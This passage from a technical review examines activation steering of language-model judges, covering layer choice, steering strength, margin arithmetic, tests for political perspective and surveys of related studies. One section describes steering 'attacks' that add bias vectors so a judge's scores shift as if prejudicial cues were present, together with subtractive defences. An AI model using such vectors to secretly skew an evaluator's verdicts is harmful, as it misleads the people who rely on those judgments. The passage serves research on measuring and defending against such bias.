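Adding a vector early gives later layers more opportunity to combine it with the text, but also to distort it. If other judges resemble Themis and Prometheus, the layers between about 15 and 25 look like a reasonable choice, because the evidence has reached the final position and the rating has not yet settled. Tam's layer 18 of 32 falls in this range, and Wu and Henriksson's midpoint falls at its edge. Anyone steering a new judge would still have to search for the right layers, with this range as a starting point. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) reports that steering typically works in only one or a few layers of a model.

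Researchers can add the vector at every position in the prompt or only at the last one. Taimeskhanov and colleagues mostly added it at every position. This choice probably matters more for a judge that compares two texts than for a model that writes them. A vector added everywhere shifts the representations of both texts in the same direction, so part of its effect may cancel out when the judge compares them. It also changes how the model represents the rubric. A vector added only at the last position affects the comparison without changing how the model represents the texts.

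Stating the push as a share of the activation's length, as Tam did, makes strengths comparable. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), which steers models that process images, multiplies α by the average length of the activations it changes, so equal values of α give equal relative pushes at every layer. The same rule would work for judges.

Increasing the steering strength α increases the intended effect, up to a point. Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered eleven language models toward concepts such as joy and evil, and the share of outputs showing the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve as α rose. Steering also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text, and when α is near zero, the added error grows with the square of α. Doubling a small α therefore roughly doubles the effect on a verdict but quadruples the added error, though predicting ordinary text is only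 a rough proxy for judging well.

At very high strengths, the prompt stops mattering. The last step before the logits rescales the activation, so only its direction affects them, and αv eventually outweighs everything else. In the earlier example, v was (0.6, −0.8). Suppose two texts have activations (3, 4) and (−4, 3), which are at right angles. With α = 100, they become (63, −76) and (56, −77), which point in almost the same direction (cosine similarity 0.998). A judge steered this strongly would return the same verdict on every text, or might return no verdict at all. At a strength of 200, the most likely next tokens for models steered toward joy included words like "happiness" and "laughter", which a judge's user couldn't read as scores.

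Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing the steering strength, α, in two steps. Researchers first find the largest α at which the output still depends on the prompt. Among smaller values, they then pick the one that has the strongest effect while keeping the loss of quality within a set limit. For a judge, they should measure quality by its verdicts, for instance by how often it returns a valid score and how well it still separates good texts from bad ones.

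### Close calls and clear ones

The effect on a single decision follows from a short calculation. Let the margin m be the logit of "A" minus the logit of "B". Leaving aside all other tokens, the probability that the judge chooses A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

A margin of zero gives 50%, and a positive margin favours A. The margin depends on the activation h at the steered layer, so one can ask how fast it changes as h moves. The gradient ∇m lists the rate of change for each number in h, and the product ∇m · v is the rate of change along the steering vector. For a small push,

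m(h + αv) ≈ m(h) + α (∇m · v)

Suppose the rate along v is −0.3. Steering with α = 2 then lowers the margin by 0.6, with very different results for two decisions:

| Decision | Margin before | Margin after | P(A) before | P(A) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close call | 0.4 | −0.2 | 60% | 45% |
| Clear case | 3.0 | 2.4 | 95% | 92% |

A judge that always returns the more likely answer changes its verdict on the close call and keeps it on the clear one. The same applies to scores, where the margin is between neighbouring numbers such as 6 and 7. The share of verdicts a vector flips therefore depends as much on the test set as on the vector. If the margin moves by 0.6, many verdicts will flip in a study that uses evenly matched essays, but few will flip in one that pairs good essays with bad ones. Reporting the change in the margin avoids this problem.

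The formula is an approximation. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) notes that the terms the formula leaves out grow with the square of the push, so doubling α roughly quadruples the error. Some evidence suggests that the approximation works well enough in practice. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) found that in Gemma-2-2B a few patterns dominate each layer's response to small changes, and that their relative strengths are similar across prompts.

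Bigelow and colleagues tested this more directly. They asked Llama-3.1-8B yes-or-no questions about whether it would say certain statements, while steering it toward personas such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. The log-odds of the persona's answer, which correspond to the margin, changed roughly linearly with steering strength. The relationship stayed roughly linear up to a strength of 3 in either direction for psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, but only up to 1.5 for the nihilist personas. A margin calculation for a judge is therefore worth checking at several strengths before anyone relies on it.

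### When the judge reasons first

Many judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Steering can then affect every token they write, and the verdict depends on those tokens. The margin formula still describes each choice of token, but applying it only to the last token no longer gives the full effect of steering on the verdict.

Suppose a judge begins with a favourable remark about essay A 60% of the time and a critical one otherwise. It then chooses A 95% of the time after a favourable start and 10% of the time after a critical one. Overall, A wins 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 10% = 61% of the time. If steering lowers the chance of a favourable start from 60% to 45%, A wins about 48% of the time, even if the vector has no direct effect on the final answer.

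The formula that Bigelow and colleagues fitted suggests that such effects add up. In their experiments the prompt also contained up to 128 examples of the persona's answers. With N examples and a steering strength of α,

log-odds of the persona's answer = b + aα + cNᵏ

where b is the model's starting inclination and k is less than 1, so that each further example counts for less. This predicted the model's average behaviour at strengths held out from the fitting very well, with a correlation of 0.98. Because the terms add, steering and examples can tip a model together when neither would do so alone. A judge's own partisan sentences might work like such examples, though that is an extrapolation from question-and-answer pairs to reasoning.

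Researchers could also separate the two routes by having the steered judge write its reasoning and then giving that text to the unsteered model for a verdict. Any remaining shift would have to come from the text, which a person can read and check. Steering only the final token would isolate the other route, but the verdict might then contradict the judge's reasoning.

### Why a constant shift is not a perspective

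Consider three equally good essays on immigration, each of which the unsteered judge gives 6 out of 10. Two steered versions of the judge might score them as follows:

| Essay | Unsteered judge | Harsher judge | Conservative judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Neutral | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Conservative | 6 | 5 | 7 |

Steering changed verdicts in both cases, but only the last column shows a perspective. A conservative judge must raise its scores for texts that suit its standpoint and lower them for texts that don't. The harsher judge lowers its scores whatever the text's slant, which is a calibration shift. A researcher who tested it only on liberal essays would see the scores fall and might conclude that steering had made it conservative.

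A single fixed vector can in principle produce the pattern in the last column. Let p be the judge's perspective and s the slant of the text, both running from negative (liberal) to positive (conservative). If the score depended on the product p × s, raising p would raise the scores of conservative texts and lower those of liberal ones, whereas if it depended on the sum p + s, raising p would raise every score equally. The vector only changes p, so later layers have to do something like the multiplication. If the vector is added after the last layer, no layers remain to do this.

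This requirement is in tension with what makes steering predictable. If layers respond to a push in nearly the same way whatever the prompt, as the work on Gemma-2-2B suggests, the margin calculation becomes more reliable and a text-dependent effect less likely. *First-Order Steering* (2026) translates the effect of fine-tuning into steering vectors. It finds that an exact translation would need a different shift for each input, so it uses the single shift that fits best across a dataset. A judge fine-tuned on conservative readers' verdicts could adjust to each essay, while its steering equivalent would start from the average adjustment.

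In Bigelow and colleagues' theory, steering adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the input. This is compatible with a perspective because the amount is added to the log-odds of the persona's answer, which was "yes" for half of the statements and "no" for the other half. Steering toward a psychopathic persona therefore made "yes" more likely for some statements and less likely for others. A partisan judge would need this kind of content-dependent effect. The evidence is encouraging, but the model was stating its own views, not evaluating other people's texts, and the theory describes averages over many statements.

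A regression can test whether a steered judge has acquired a perspective. Researchers collect many texts, have people rate the slant of each one, and let the judge score every text at several positive and negative strengths. They then fit

yᵢ = uᵢ + b₁α + b₂(α × sᵢ) + error

Here yᵢ is the judge's score for text i at strength α, and uᵢ is the judge's unsteered level for that text, which reflects the text's quality. The slant sᵢ runs from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative). The coefficient b₁ measures the calibration shift. The interaction coefficient b₂ measures how much the effect of steering depends on slant, and it should be positive for a vector that points toward conservatism.

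Suppose the fit gives b₁ = −0.25 and b₂ = 0.5. At α = 2, a neutral text loses half a point, a fully liberal one loses 1.5 points, and a fully conservative one gains half a point. The judge has become both harsher and more conservative. If b₂ were only 0.1, the judge would still lean slightly conservative, but every text would lose points, with liberal texts losing more than conservative ones.

When the judge chooses between two texts, the margin replaces the score, and the difference in slant, s_A − s_B, replaces sᵢ. The coefficient b₁ then measures a growing preference for whichever text comes first. This position bias has no political content, and showing each pair in both orders cancels it.

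The test can mislead if researchers run it on flipped verdicts or probabilities. Suppose the liberal essays in a test set win by a margin of 0.4 and the conservative ones by 3.0. A constant shift of −0.6 then lowers the liberal essays' probability of winning by 15 percentage points and the conservative essays' by fewer than 4. The vector has shifted both groups' margins equally, but the change in probabilities looks like a conservative bias. Running the regression on margins removes the problem. Researchers should also match texts for length and tone, because a vector that affects long texts more than short ones will produce an interaction with slant if one side's texts are longer.

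Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama-2-7b-chat on 36 sets of questions with two possible answers, covering behaviour and personality, and found that the same vector's effect differed from question to question. Steering was more reliable when the pairs of examples used to compute a vector gave similar directions, which researchers can check in advance. If a vector shifts a judge's verdicts more on some texts than on others, that unevenness counts as a perspective only if it follows the slant of the texts.

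The same test would help answer the open question of whether the political vectors represent "this text is conservative" or "evaluate this as a conservative would". If a vector makes every text look more conservative to a judge that mildly prefers liberal ones, all scores should fall by about the same amount. This drop would appear in b₁ and leave b₂ near zero.

### Steering a judge with irrelevant cues

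The fullest causal study of a steered judge concerns biases that have little to do with politics. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how judges react to surface cues that should not affect a score. The researchers collected answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks and altered each answer in seven ways, with a positive and a negative version of each alteration. The cues concerned the answer's stated source, its length, other reviewers' opinions, citations, tone, claims of careful revision and the author's social identity. One note said that 19% of previous reviewers had rated the answer as high-quality, and another named a known extremist as the answer's author.

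Seven judges scored the answers from 1 to 10. Negative cues lowered the scores of all seven, with average drops ranging from 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 to 0.94 for Qwen3-14B. Most positive cues had little effect. Human raters who compared altered and original answers saw almost no difference in quality. Asking GPT-4.1 for written reasoning did not prevent the drop. Under strict grading instructions, negative cues lowered its scores by 0.35 points with reasoning and 0.36 without.

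Xu and colleagues then recorded activations at the final position in three of the judges, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, with and without each cue. They estimated a direction for each bias from cases where the cue had moved the score by at least two points. In Llama-3.1-8B at layer 25, a cue's effect on the activations varied along several directions. The main direction accounted for 39–47% of the variation, and five directions together accounted for 83–89%.

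The steering results cover only Llama-3.1-8B judging without written reasoning. In an "attack", the researchers added the vector to the activations for an unaltered answer to see whether the score would change as if the cue were present. In a "defence", they subtracted it from the activations for an altered answer to see whether the original score would return.

A search set the steering strength α, requiring that at least 93% of the outputs be valid scores and that the steered scores preserve the ranking of the answers at least as well as the written cue did. The search doubled α until one of these conditions failed, narrowed down the limit, and then looked for the best value just below it. The chosen strengths ranged from 2.19 at layer 7 to 75.75 at layer 31, so a strength that works for one bias and layer is a poor guide to the strength needed for another.

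The attacks moved scores about twice as far as the written cues. The table gives the shift in points for four negative cues, measured as the average distance scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For the table's two controls, the researchers replaced the vector with a random direction or with the vectors for other biases, at the same strength and layer.

| Negative cue | Written cue | Steering with its own vector | Other biases' vectors | Random directions |
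|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers disliked the answer | 1.66 | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Author's social identity | 1.45 | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Missing citations | 0.78 | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Unreviewed AI output | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

Across all six attacks tested, random directions had an effect roughly 6 to 11 times weaker. The paper describes the gap as at least tenfold, but its figures support that for only one of the six attacks. The gap still shows that the scores did not move simply because the model was disturbed. But this is an easy control to pass, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to nearly everything the model represents, including whatever determines the score.

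The swapped vectors are a more informative control than random directions. The matching vector worked 2 to 2.5 times better than the swapped ones, which in turn worked 2.8 to 4.5 times better than random directions. The biases therefore seem to share a component, perhaps a general tendency to give lower scores, while each also has a distinct component. An equivalent test of a political vector would compare it with an equally strong vector for harshness or another non-political trait, because a random direction would be far too weak a control.

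Subtracting the vector also worked as a defence. For the three biases tested, it removed 52–62% of the distance between the biased and original scores, compared with 9–15% when a language model rewrote the answer to neutralise the cue. On cases not used to estimate the vector, it still removed 45–54%. This is good evidence that the vectors capture more than chance features of the examples, but weaker evidence that they isolate a particular bias, because a vector for general harshness would also lower scores when added and raise them when subtracted.

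The condition on ranking was lenient. The attack based on other reviewers' opinions left a rank correlation of only 0.58 with the original scores, but it passed because the written cue had left 0.51. When the defence had to keep a correlation of at least 0.85, the reduction fell to 38–45%. This condition is harder to apply to political perspectives, because a judge steered toward a conservative view should rank some conservative texts above liberal ones that it used to prefer. A minimum correlation across all texts would penalise that change, so it would make more sense to require a stable ranking among texts with the same slant.

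Five of the six strongest attacks added the vector at the last layer, and the other added it at the layer before. Adding it at the last layer is too late to change how the judge evaluates an answer, so these results mostly show that researchers can change the score directly. The best defences used layers 24 to 29, which leaves the model some later layers to process the change.

Xu and colleagues claim that pushing along their directions is sufficient to produce or reduce biased scores, but not that a judge reacting to a real cue relies on the same path. To show that, researchers would have to trace or block the path while the cue is present and see whether the cue's effect disappears. Sufficiency might be enough for assigning a perspective, since the aim is to obtain certain verdicts and not to explain how the model would reach them unaided. The larger gap is that the experiments did not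 test whether a vector can raise some scores and lower others depending on the answer, as a political vector must. Each cue in the study pushes scores one way whatever the answer says.

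## Whether political directions change judgments as well as prose

Researchers have mostly tested political directions by their effect on what a steered model writes. *Steering Towards Fairness*, for example, scores replies by counting keywords, with "equality" counted as progressive and "heritage" as conservative. Combining the vectors from five layers reduced social bias by about half on this measure and economic bias by less than 5%. Keyword counts are of little use for evaluating a judge, because it may return only a number.

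Steering can also change how a model argues without changing its conclusion. Tam had a steered Llama 3.1 complete the sentence "Repealing Obamacare would". The model opposed repeal in both directions, but it used an apparently invented quotation from a Democratic politician when steered left and cited three medical associations when steered right. A vector that mainly changes vocabulary and choice of authorities might leave a judge's verdicts unchanged.

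### Labelling the slant of a statement

The most direct test is *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2025). Zhang took the direction that Kim and colleagues fitted to lawmakers' voting scores and used the same method to steer Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on three tasks. In one of them, the model acts as a judge and labels the political slant of other people's statements.

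GPT-4o-mini wrote 240 one-sentence statements in the voices of members of Congress, 40 on each of six topics: abortion, the border wall, bathroom access for transgender people, and aid to Ukraine, Israel and Gaza. The steered models then labeled each statement as leaning liberal or conservative. Zhang repeated this at seven steering strengths, from −30 (liberal) to 30 (conservative), and correlated the strength with the average label. In the table, a negative correlation means steering a model toward one side made it assign more statements to the other side.

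| Attention heads steered | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.43 | −0.55 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.67 | 0.35 | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.81 |

With 32 heads steered at full strength, Llama-2 called most statements conservative when steered left and the great majority liberal when steered right. Zhang compares this to a change of viewpoint, since nearly everything looks conservative to someone on the far left. Llama-3.1 mostly did the opposite, calling more statements liberal when steered left.

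In these results, Llama-3.1 behaves as if a political vector represents "this text is conservative", while Llama-2 behaves as if it represents "evaluate this as a conservative would". The method was the same for both, so what the vector represents seems to need to be tested in each model.

The correlations show how regular the effect is, but not how large. Each is based on only seven averages, and labels that moved by a hundredth of a point at every step would give a perfect −1. With seven points, a correlation must exceed about 0.75 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level, and five of the fifteen don't. In Llama-3.1 and Qwen, the sign depends on how many heads are steered. The paper's stated coding of the labels would reverse every sign in the table, but its caption and its Llama-2 example support the reading given here. The clearest reversal also comes from strengths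 of ±30, which Zhang left out of the voting task because they often made the models incoherent.

Zhang also reports that steering left changed the labels less than steering right did. The correlations can't show this, and Zhang elsewhere calls the Llama-2 reversal symmetric.

The statements vary in slant, as the interaction test requires, but the paper only reports averages across all of them. That makes it impossible to tell a judge with a new viewpoint from one that has become more likely to answer "liberal". Splitting the labels by the slant of the statements might not help much, because a changed viewpoint should shift nearly all slant labels the same way. It would be better to ask the judge how convincing each of the same 240 statements is. A judge with a conservative perspective should then raise some scores and lower others, and each statement's slant could be measured by the voting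 record of the lawmaker behind it.

### Simulated votes and neutral rewrites

In the voting task, the three models chose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 40 versions of a question, speaking either as a liberal or as a conservative. All three chose Biden almost regardless of steering when they spoke as liberals. Steering affected them differently when they spoke as conservatives. Llama-3.1 moved toward Trump when steered right and toward Biden when steered left, Qwen barely moved, and Llama-2 became more likely to choose Biden when steered right. The paper plots the average votes but doesn't give effect sizes.

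Zhang infers that voting depends partly on something other than the liberal–conservative direction. The liberal half of the task is weak evidence for this. A liberal would fairly obviously choose Biden over Trump, so a model that still says "Biden" when steered to the right is answering correctly. In a clear case like this, with a wide margin between the two answers, even a vector that works well should flip few verdicts. The conservative half is stronger evidence, because the models did not reliably give the obvious answer, Trump.

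One of Zhang's explanations is that reinforcement learning from human feedback taught the models to prefer socially acceptable answers. This can't be literally true of Llama-3.1, because Meta used no reinforcement learning in that model's post-training, as Tam (2026) points out in *The Neutral Mask*. But Meta did train it on preferences by another method, which might have had a similar effect.

The votes also suggest a simpler explanation for Llama-2's labels. When steered right, Llama-2 labeled statements "liberal" more often and, when answering as a conservative, chose Biden more often. Llama-3.1 used the label "conservative" more often and chose Trump more often. A conservative viewpoint could explain why Llama-2 labeled other people's statements liberal, but not why it chose Biden. Perhaps steering right makes liberal-sounding short answers more likely in Llama-2 and conservative-sounding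 ones more likely in Llama-3.1. This is a guess, because the voting effects were weak, but it would explain the results of both tasks without assuming that either model acquired a perspective.

For the third task, Zhang asked Llama-2 to rewrite the 240 statements neutrally at steering strengths of −30, 0 and 30, and GPT-5 rated the results. The rewrites shifted politically in the direction of the steering. For example, one original statement asked schools to respect privacy and make all students feel safe. The model's "neutral" version mentioned "systemic oppression" when steered left, and when steered right it focused on individuals' actions and then became incoherent. Zhang reports that steering left consistently produced coherent text, while steering right often damaged it.

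Rewriting a text neutrally requires some judgment of what counts as neutral, but a slanted rewrite doesn't prove that steering changed this judgment. The steered model might still be able to identify neutral text but not write it. The model did present its slanted text as neutral, but this is weak evidence of changed judgment because the prompt supplied the opening words "Here's a neutral version of the text". Asking the steered model which of two finished rewrites is more neutral would test its judgment more directly.

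Even so, comparing the tasks is useful. In Llama-2, steering right moved the prose to the right but the slant labels to the left. Someone who had tested the vector only on prose could easily have predicted that the labels would move right too.

### What else the lawmaker direction represents

Zhang's master's thesis, *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (2026), repeats the text experiments and extends them to images. It suggests that votes may also have been hard to steer because an instruction to answer "as a liberal" already shifts the activations so far that a vector adds little. If so, combining a persona prompt with a steering vector could hide the vector's own effect.

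For the image experiments, Zhang applied the direction found from text to Qwen3-VL, a model that reads both text and images. On 550 official portraits of members of Congress, the scores correlated with the members' voting records at 0.54. The correlation was 0.58 for 1,367 images that members had posted on Twitter, with scores averaged by member. Stock photographs of diverse crowds, Pride symbols and public transport scored toward the liberal end, while those of cattle, cowboys and petrol stations scored toward the conservative end. Zhang also used the direction to steer an image generator given the prompt "A politician". Steering left produced softer expressions, and steering right produced more severe ones.

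This shows how much the direction picks up besides policy, though none of it involves verdicts. Zhang acknowledges that the direction probably mixes ideology with recognition of politicians and their parties, and proposes building another from party manifestos for comparison. A judge steered along the current direction might react more to a senator's name in an essay than to the argument. Researchers could check this by removing the names and having the judge score the essay again.

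A model can also represent a text's politics without using that information in its verdict. When Tam asked Llama-3.1-8B which party a congressional tweet came from, it was right 64.4% of the time. A probe reading the model's activations would classify about 84% of tweets correctly with a cut-off at zero. That estimate uses the averages and spreads Tam reports for the probe's scores, and assumes that the scores are roughly bell-shaped and the parties equally represented. The probe had the advantage of training on labelled tweets, but the gap is still large.

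The format of the answer also matters. The instruction-tuned Llama-3.1 completed all 84 unfinished sentences it was given, many of them on contested issues, in neutral, balanced language. Tam argues that the left-leaning bias found in other studies may come from questionnaires that force a model to agree or disagree, which rules out a balanced answer. A judge that must choose between two texts can't give a balanced answer either, so it could show a lean in its verdicts that never appears in its prose.

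Zhang's conclusion that models have several, partly separate political representations is plausible, but Hu and colleagues' four political dimensions support it more directly than the voting task does. So do Tam's experiments, which removed the partisan direction from the activations instead of adding it. Some completions became neutral, but the model still continued "Medicare for All would" with "a step back for patient care". Partisan information may therefore also lie outside the direction, or, as Tam notes, later layers might rebuild what was removed. In either case, a vector that works on essays has to be tested again on verdicts, with the model, number of heads and answer format that the judge will use.

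### Correcting the label instead of the activations

*Ideology as a Problem* tries to match a model's ideology labels to those of particular annotators without steering its activations at all. The model reads a tweet and produces logits for "left", "center" and "right". Two probes then read the activation h and compute a direction s and a non-negative score g:

s = v₁ · h + b₁

g = softplus(v₂ · h + b₂)

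Softplus is a function that turns any number into a positive one. The method adds these values to the original logits L, C and R:

new L = L − s − g/2

new C = C + μg

new R = R + μs − g/2

Here μ is between 0 and 1. A positive s moves the verdict to the right, while g reduces support for both sides and adds some of it to the centre. Suppose the logits are 2.0 for left, 0.5 for centre and 1.0 for right. With s = 1, g = 0.4 and μ = 0.5, they become 0.8, 0.7 and 1.3, and the label changes from left to right.

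The researchers fitted the correction's parameters (v₁, v₂, b₁, b₂ and μ) to a fifth of the labelled tweets in the MITweet dataset. Accuracy rose from 45% to 66% for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 47% to 67% for Llama-3-8B. Putting five examples of each label in the prompt gave accuracies of only 49% and 54%, respectively. Before the correction, Qwen labelled almost everything as left.

These gains are large, but they don't show a better match to individual annotators. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2023) built MITweet, described in *Ideology Takes Multiple Looks*, by having three annotators label each tweet, taking the majority label, and discarding tweets on which no agreement emerged. The correction was therefore trained on consensus labels, without the tweets annotators disagreed on most.

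Some of the improvement may come from learning the dataset's definitions. MITweet labels ideology separately on twelve facets. On the "personal right" facet, support for individual rights counts as right-leaning, and Liu and colleagues report that 87.6% of the relevant tweets about Black Lives Matter are labeled right-leaning. A model that uses the everyday American meaning of "left" will get these wrong. *Ideology as a Problem* gives separate results for five facets, and of these, "personal right" began with the lowest score and improved the most.

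Always giving the most common label for each facet would do about as well on accuracy. Based on the label counts for the whole dataset, this rule would be right 62% of the time if every facet counts equally, and 72% if every label does. On macro-F1, which gives rare labels as much weight as common ones, the corrected models score 48 and 51, while the rule would score about 25 or 58, again depending on the averaging. The paper doesn't compare its method with this rule, so the results can't show whether the correction depends on the text or is a fixed shift for each facet.

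The design itself could produce that separation. A fixed vector added after the last layer shifts the logits equally for every text, apart from the effect of rescaling, whereas s and g are computed from each text's activation. The correction can therefore shift the label left for one text and right for another. It can't change how the model reads a text or what it writes before the verdict, so a judge that reasons first would give its usual reasons and then sometimes a label that contradicts them.

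The paper announces a comparison with activation steering but reports no results. The comparison would be worth running on labels from individual annotators whose politics are known, using the same training examples for both methods. If the logit correction matched those annotators' labels on new texts as well as steering did, there would be little reason to risk steering's side effects in a judge that returns only a label. If steering did better, especially on topics absent from the training examples, that would suggest that representing a perspective takes more than moving the boundaries between labels.

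### Emotions that move political answers

A political vector may change verdicts through something that isn't political. In *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues steered models with emotion vectors and had them answer the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voter-advice questionnaire. Users agree, disagree or stay neutral on a series of policy statements, and the tool ranks the parties by how closely their official positions match the user's (*Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models*, 2024).

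In Mistral-7B, vectors for positive emotions moved answers on individual policies to the left, and vectors for negative emotions moved them to the right. The ranking of parties stayed much the same in all 84 steered conditions. The finding rests on this one small model because Qwen-2.5-7B gave fixed answers to 89% of the questionnaire's 38 statements and Gemma-2-9B to 95%, which left only about four and two answers that could change.

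The stable ranking isn't surprising, because a few changed answers rarely reorder parties. If a model agrees with one party on 28 statements and with another on 22, three answers have to switch from the first party's side to the second's to produce a tie. A study that reported only the closest party would therefore have missed the effect of emotion. Larger changes do occur in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), where fine-tuning on left-coded data moved models closest to Die Linke, a party of the left, and one right-coded version switched to the pro-market FDP.

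Hollbeck and colleagues also built a vector for moral reasoning by contrasting following duties with weighing consequences. In Mistral-7B it changed answers to moral scenarios as intended (the correlation with steering strength was −0.97), but the effect did not carry over to either of the political tests they used. So a vector can be effective without disturbing political answers, and the mere act of steering can't explain the effect of the emotion vectors.

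This design can distinguish a political shift from a general one if agreeing is the left-wing answer to some statements and the right-wing answer to others. A model that had merely become more agreeable would then shift left on some statements and right on others. The emotion vectors pass this interaction test but aren't political, so passing it is necessary but not sufficient to show that a vector represents a perspective.

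Judges that label ideology may be especially vulnerable to this problem. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) finds that sentiment toward Democratic figures shifts the ideology labels of news articles to the left, and sentiment toward Republican figures shifts them to the right. Both human annotators and models show this pattern. A vector that made every text seem warmer could therefore shift the labels of articles about Biden and Trump in opposite directions, producing an interaction with slant without any change in political standpoint.

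To control for this, researchers would use equally strong vectors for joy and anger alongside the harshness control and fit the same regression to each. Only the amount by which the political vector's interaction exceeds those of the controls would count as evidence of a perspective. A moral-reasoning vector like the one in Mistral-7B would also be a useful control, since it has a demonstrated effect but should not change political verdicts.

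### Comparisons with human partisans

A general shift in ratings is sometimes part of a perspective. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), models prompted to act as jurors rated cases more severely when assigned a conservative ideology and less severely when assigned a liberal one, with neutral jurors in between. A regression on cases like these would show a calibration shift and perhaps no interaction, even though the perspective may well imply being tougher on defendants. To distinguish the perspective from a calibration shift alone, the test set would need cases in which conservatives might be more lenient, such as one against a homeowner who shot an intruder.

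Testing whether partisans really would be more lenient, or whether a judge has adopted their perspective, requires data from people. I found no study that steers a judge politically and compares its verdicts with those of human partisans. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) comes closest, but it uses prompts instead of steering. People with different political identities rated the accuracy of left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning headlines, and models prompted with the same identities did the same. Because the study varies both the rater's identity and the headline's slant, a model that was more sceptical of every headline would not be mistaken for a partisan.

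People rated neutral headlines highest, then those favouring their own side, then those favouring the other side. The gap between own-side and other-side ratings was 86% as large as the human gap in GPT 5.2 and 36% as large in Gemma, while Llama's ratings did not depend on political identity. Researchers could make the missing comparison, at least for open models, by repeating the experiment with a steering vector instead of the identity prompt. They would have to score neutral headlines separately, because a linear interaction with slant can't represent raters who rate neutral headlines highest. A steered judge that preferred its own side's headlines to neutral ones would pass the interaction test but still differ from the people it was meant to represent.

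## Combining several values in one judge

A conservative reader may care about both public safety and individual freedom, which conflict when the reader judges an essay in favour of a night-time curfew. Two conservatives who weigh the two values differently will rate the essay differently, so a single "conservative" vector can't represent them both. Even separating four political dimensions, as Hu and colleagues did, doesn't determine how much each should count.

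The obvious way to combine values is to build one vector for each and add them in the desired proportions. However, vectors for different values usually overlap, so steering one value also changes others, an unintended effect called spillover. Most of the evidence on spillover comes from studies in which steered models write text and unsteered judges rate it. The exception is a study in which steered models chose between two answers, which is closer to a verdict.

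### What happens when vectors are added

Suppose the vector for tradition is v₁ = (1, 0) and the vector for security is v₂ = (0.5, 0.87). Both have length 1, and their cosine is 0.5. Steering toward tradition with a strength of 2 moves the activation by 2 along v₁, but also by 2 × 0.5 = 1 along v₂. Steering toward both values with a strength of 2 therefore moves the activation by 3 along each vector, which overshoots the intended 2. If the cosine were −0.5, as it might be for conformity and independence, the same steering would move the activation by only 1 along each vector, because the two shifts would partly cancel.

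One remedy is to make the vectors orthogonal (at right angles) by subtracting from v₂ the part that lies along v₁. This leaves v₂ − 0.5v₁ = (0, 0.87), and steering along this remainder doesn't affect tradition. However, steering along v₁ toward tradition still affects security, and the result depends on which vector is left unchanged. The subtraction also removes what the two values share. If respect for authority belongs to both tradition and conformity, orthogonalising could remove it from the conformity vector. The remainder keeps 87% of v₂'s length at a cosine of 0.5, but only 34% at 0.94.

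Another remedy keeps the vectors and chooses their strengths together. To move tradition by 2 and security by 0, solve:

α₁ + 0.5α₂ = 2

0.5α₁ + α₂ = 0

The solution is α₁ = 2.67 and α₂ = −1.33, so the push adds extra tradition and subtracts some security. For any number of values, the strengths are α = G⁻¹w, where G is the matrix of cosines between the vectors and w is the list of desired changes. The required strengths grow steeply as the vectors overlap more. At a cosine of 0.87, the same change requires strengths of 8.2 and −7.2, which mostly cancel, and the resulting push is twice as long as the uncorrected one.

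### Which vectors reproduce the structure of human values

Psychology would predict some of the overlap that both remedies treat as an error. Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values arranges values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as tradition and conformity, tend to matter to the same people, while values on opposite sides, such as conformity and self-direction, conflict.

Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, tested whether steering vectors have this arrangement. They used a version of the theory with 20 values spaced 18 degrees apart, so the predicted similarity is about 0.95 for neighbours and −1 for opposites. For each value, they collected questions with one answer that expresses the value and one that doesn't, then built vectors from 200 of these examples using seven methods. They subtracted the average of all 20 vectors from each one to remove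 anything the values share, then compared the similarities between the resulting vectors with the theory's predictions.

The table gives the rank correlation with the theory and the percentage-point gain in how often the model chose the answer expressing the target value. The first four methods derive vectors from activations on contrasting answers. The last three search for a change that makes the model prefer the desired answer.

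| Method | Qwen3.5-9B: correlation | Qwen3.5-9B: gain | Llama-3.1-8B: correlation | Llama-3.1-8B: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS (sparse features) | 0.51 | 10.0 | 0.42 | 19.9 |
| CAA (mean difference) | 0.46 | 11.7 | 0.50 | 17.6 |
| SphericalSteer (rotation) | 0.40 | 9.4 | 0.49 | 17.6 |
| ODESteer (series of small steps) | 0.27 | 9.7 | 0.31 | 6.6 |
| BiPO | 0.12 | 8.9 | 0.11 | 6.3 |
| OPT | 0.11 | 9.6 | −0.05 | 6.0 |
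| COLD-Steer | 0.03 | 5.5 | −0.04 | 7.5 |

OPT and BiPO steered Qwen about as well as most of the other methods did, but they did not recover the circle. This kind of search can find any direction that changes the answer, even one the model does not use to represent the value. On Llama, the three methods with the highest correlations gained more than twice as much as the rest, although the paper describes the two groups as comparable at steering. The highest correlation, 0.51, accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in similarity.

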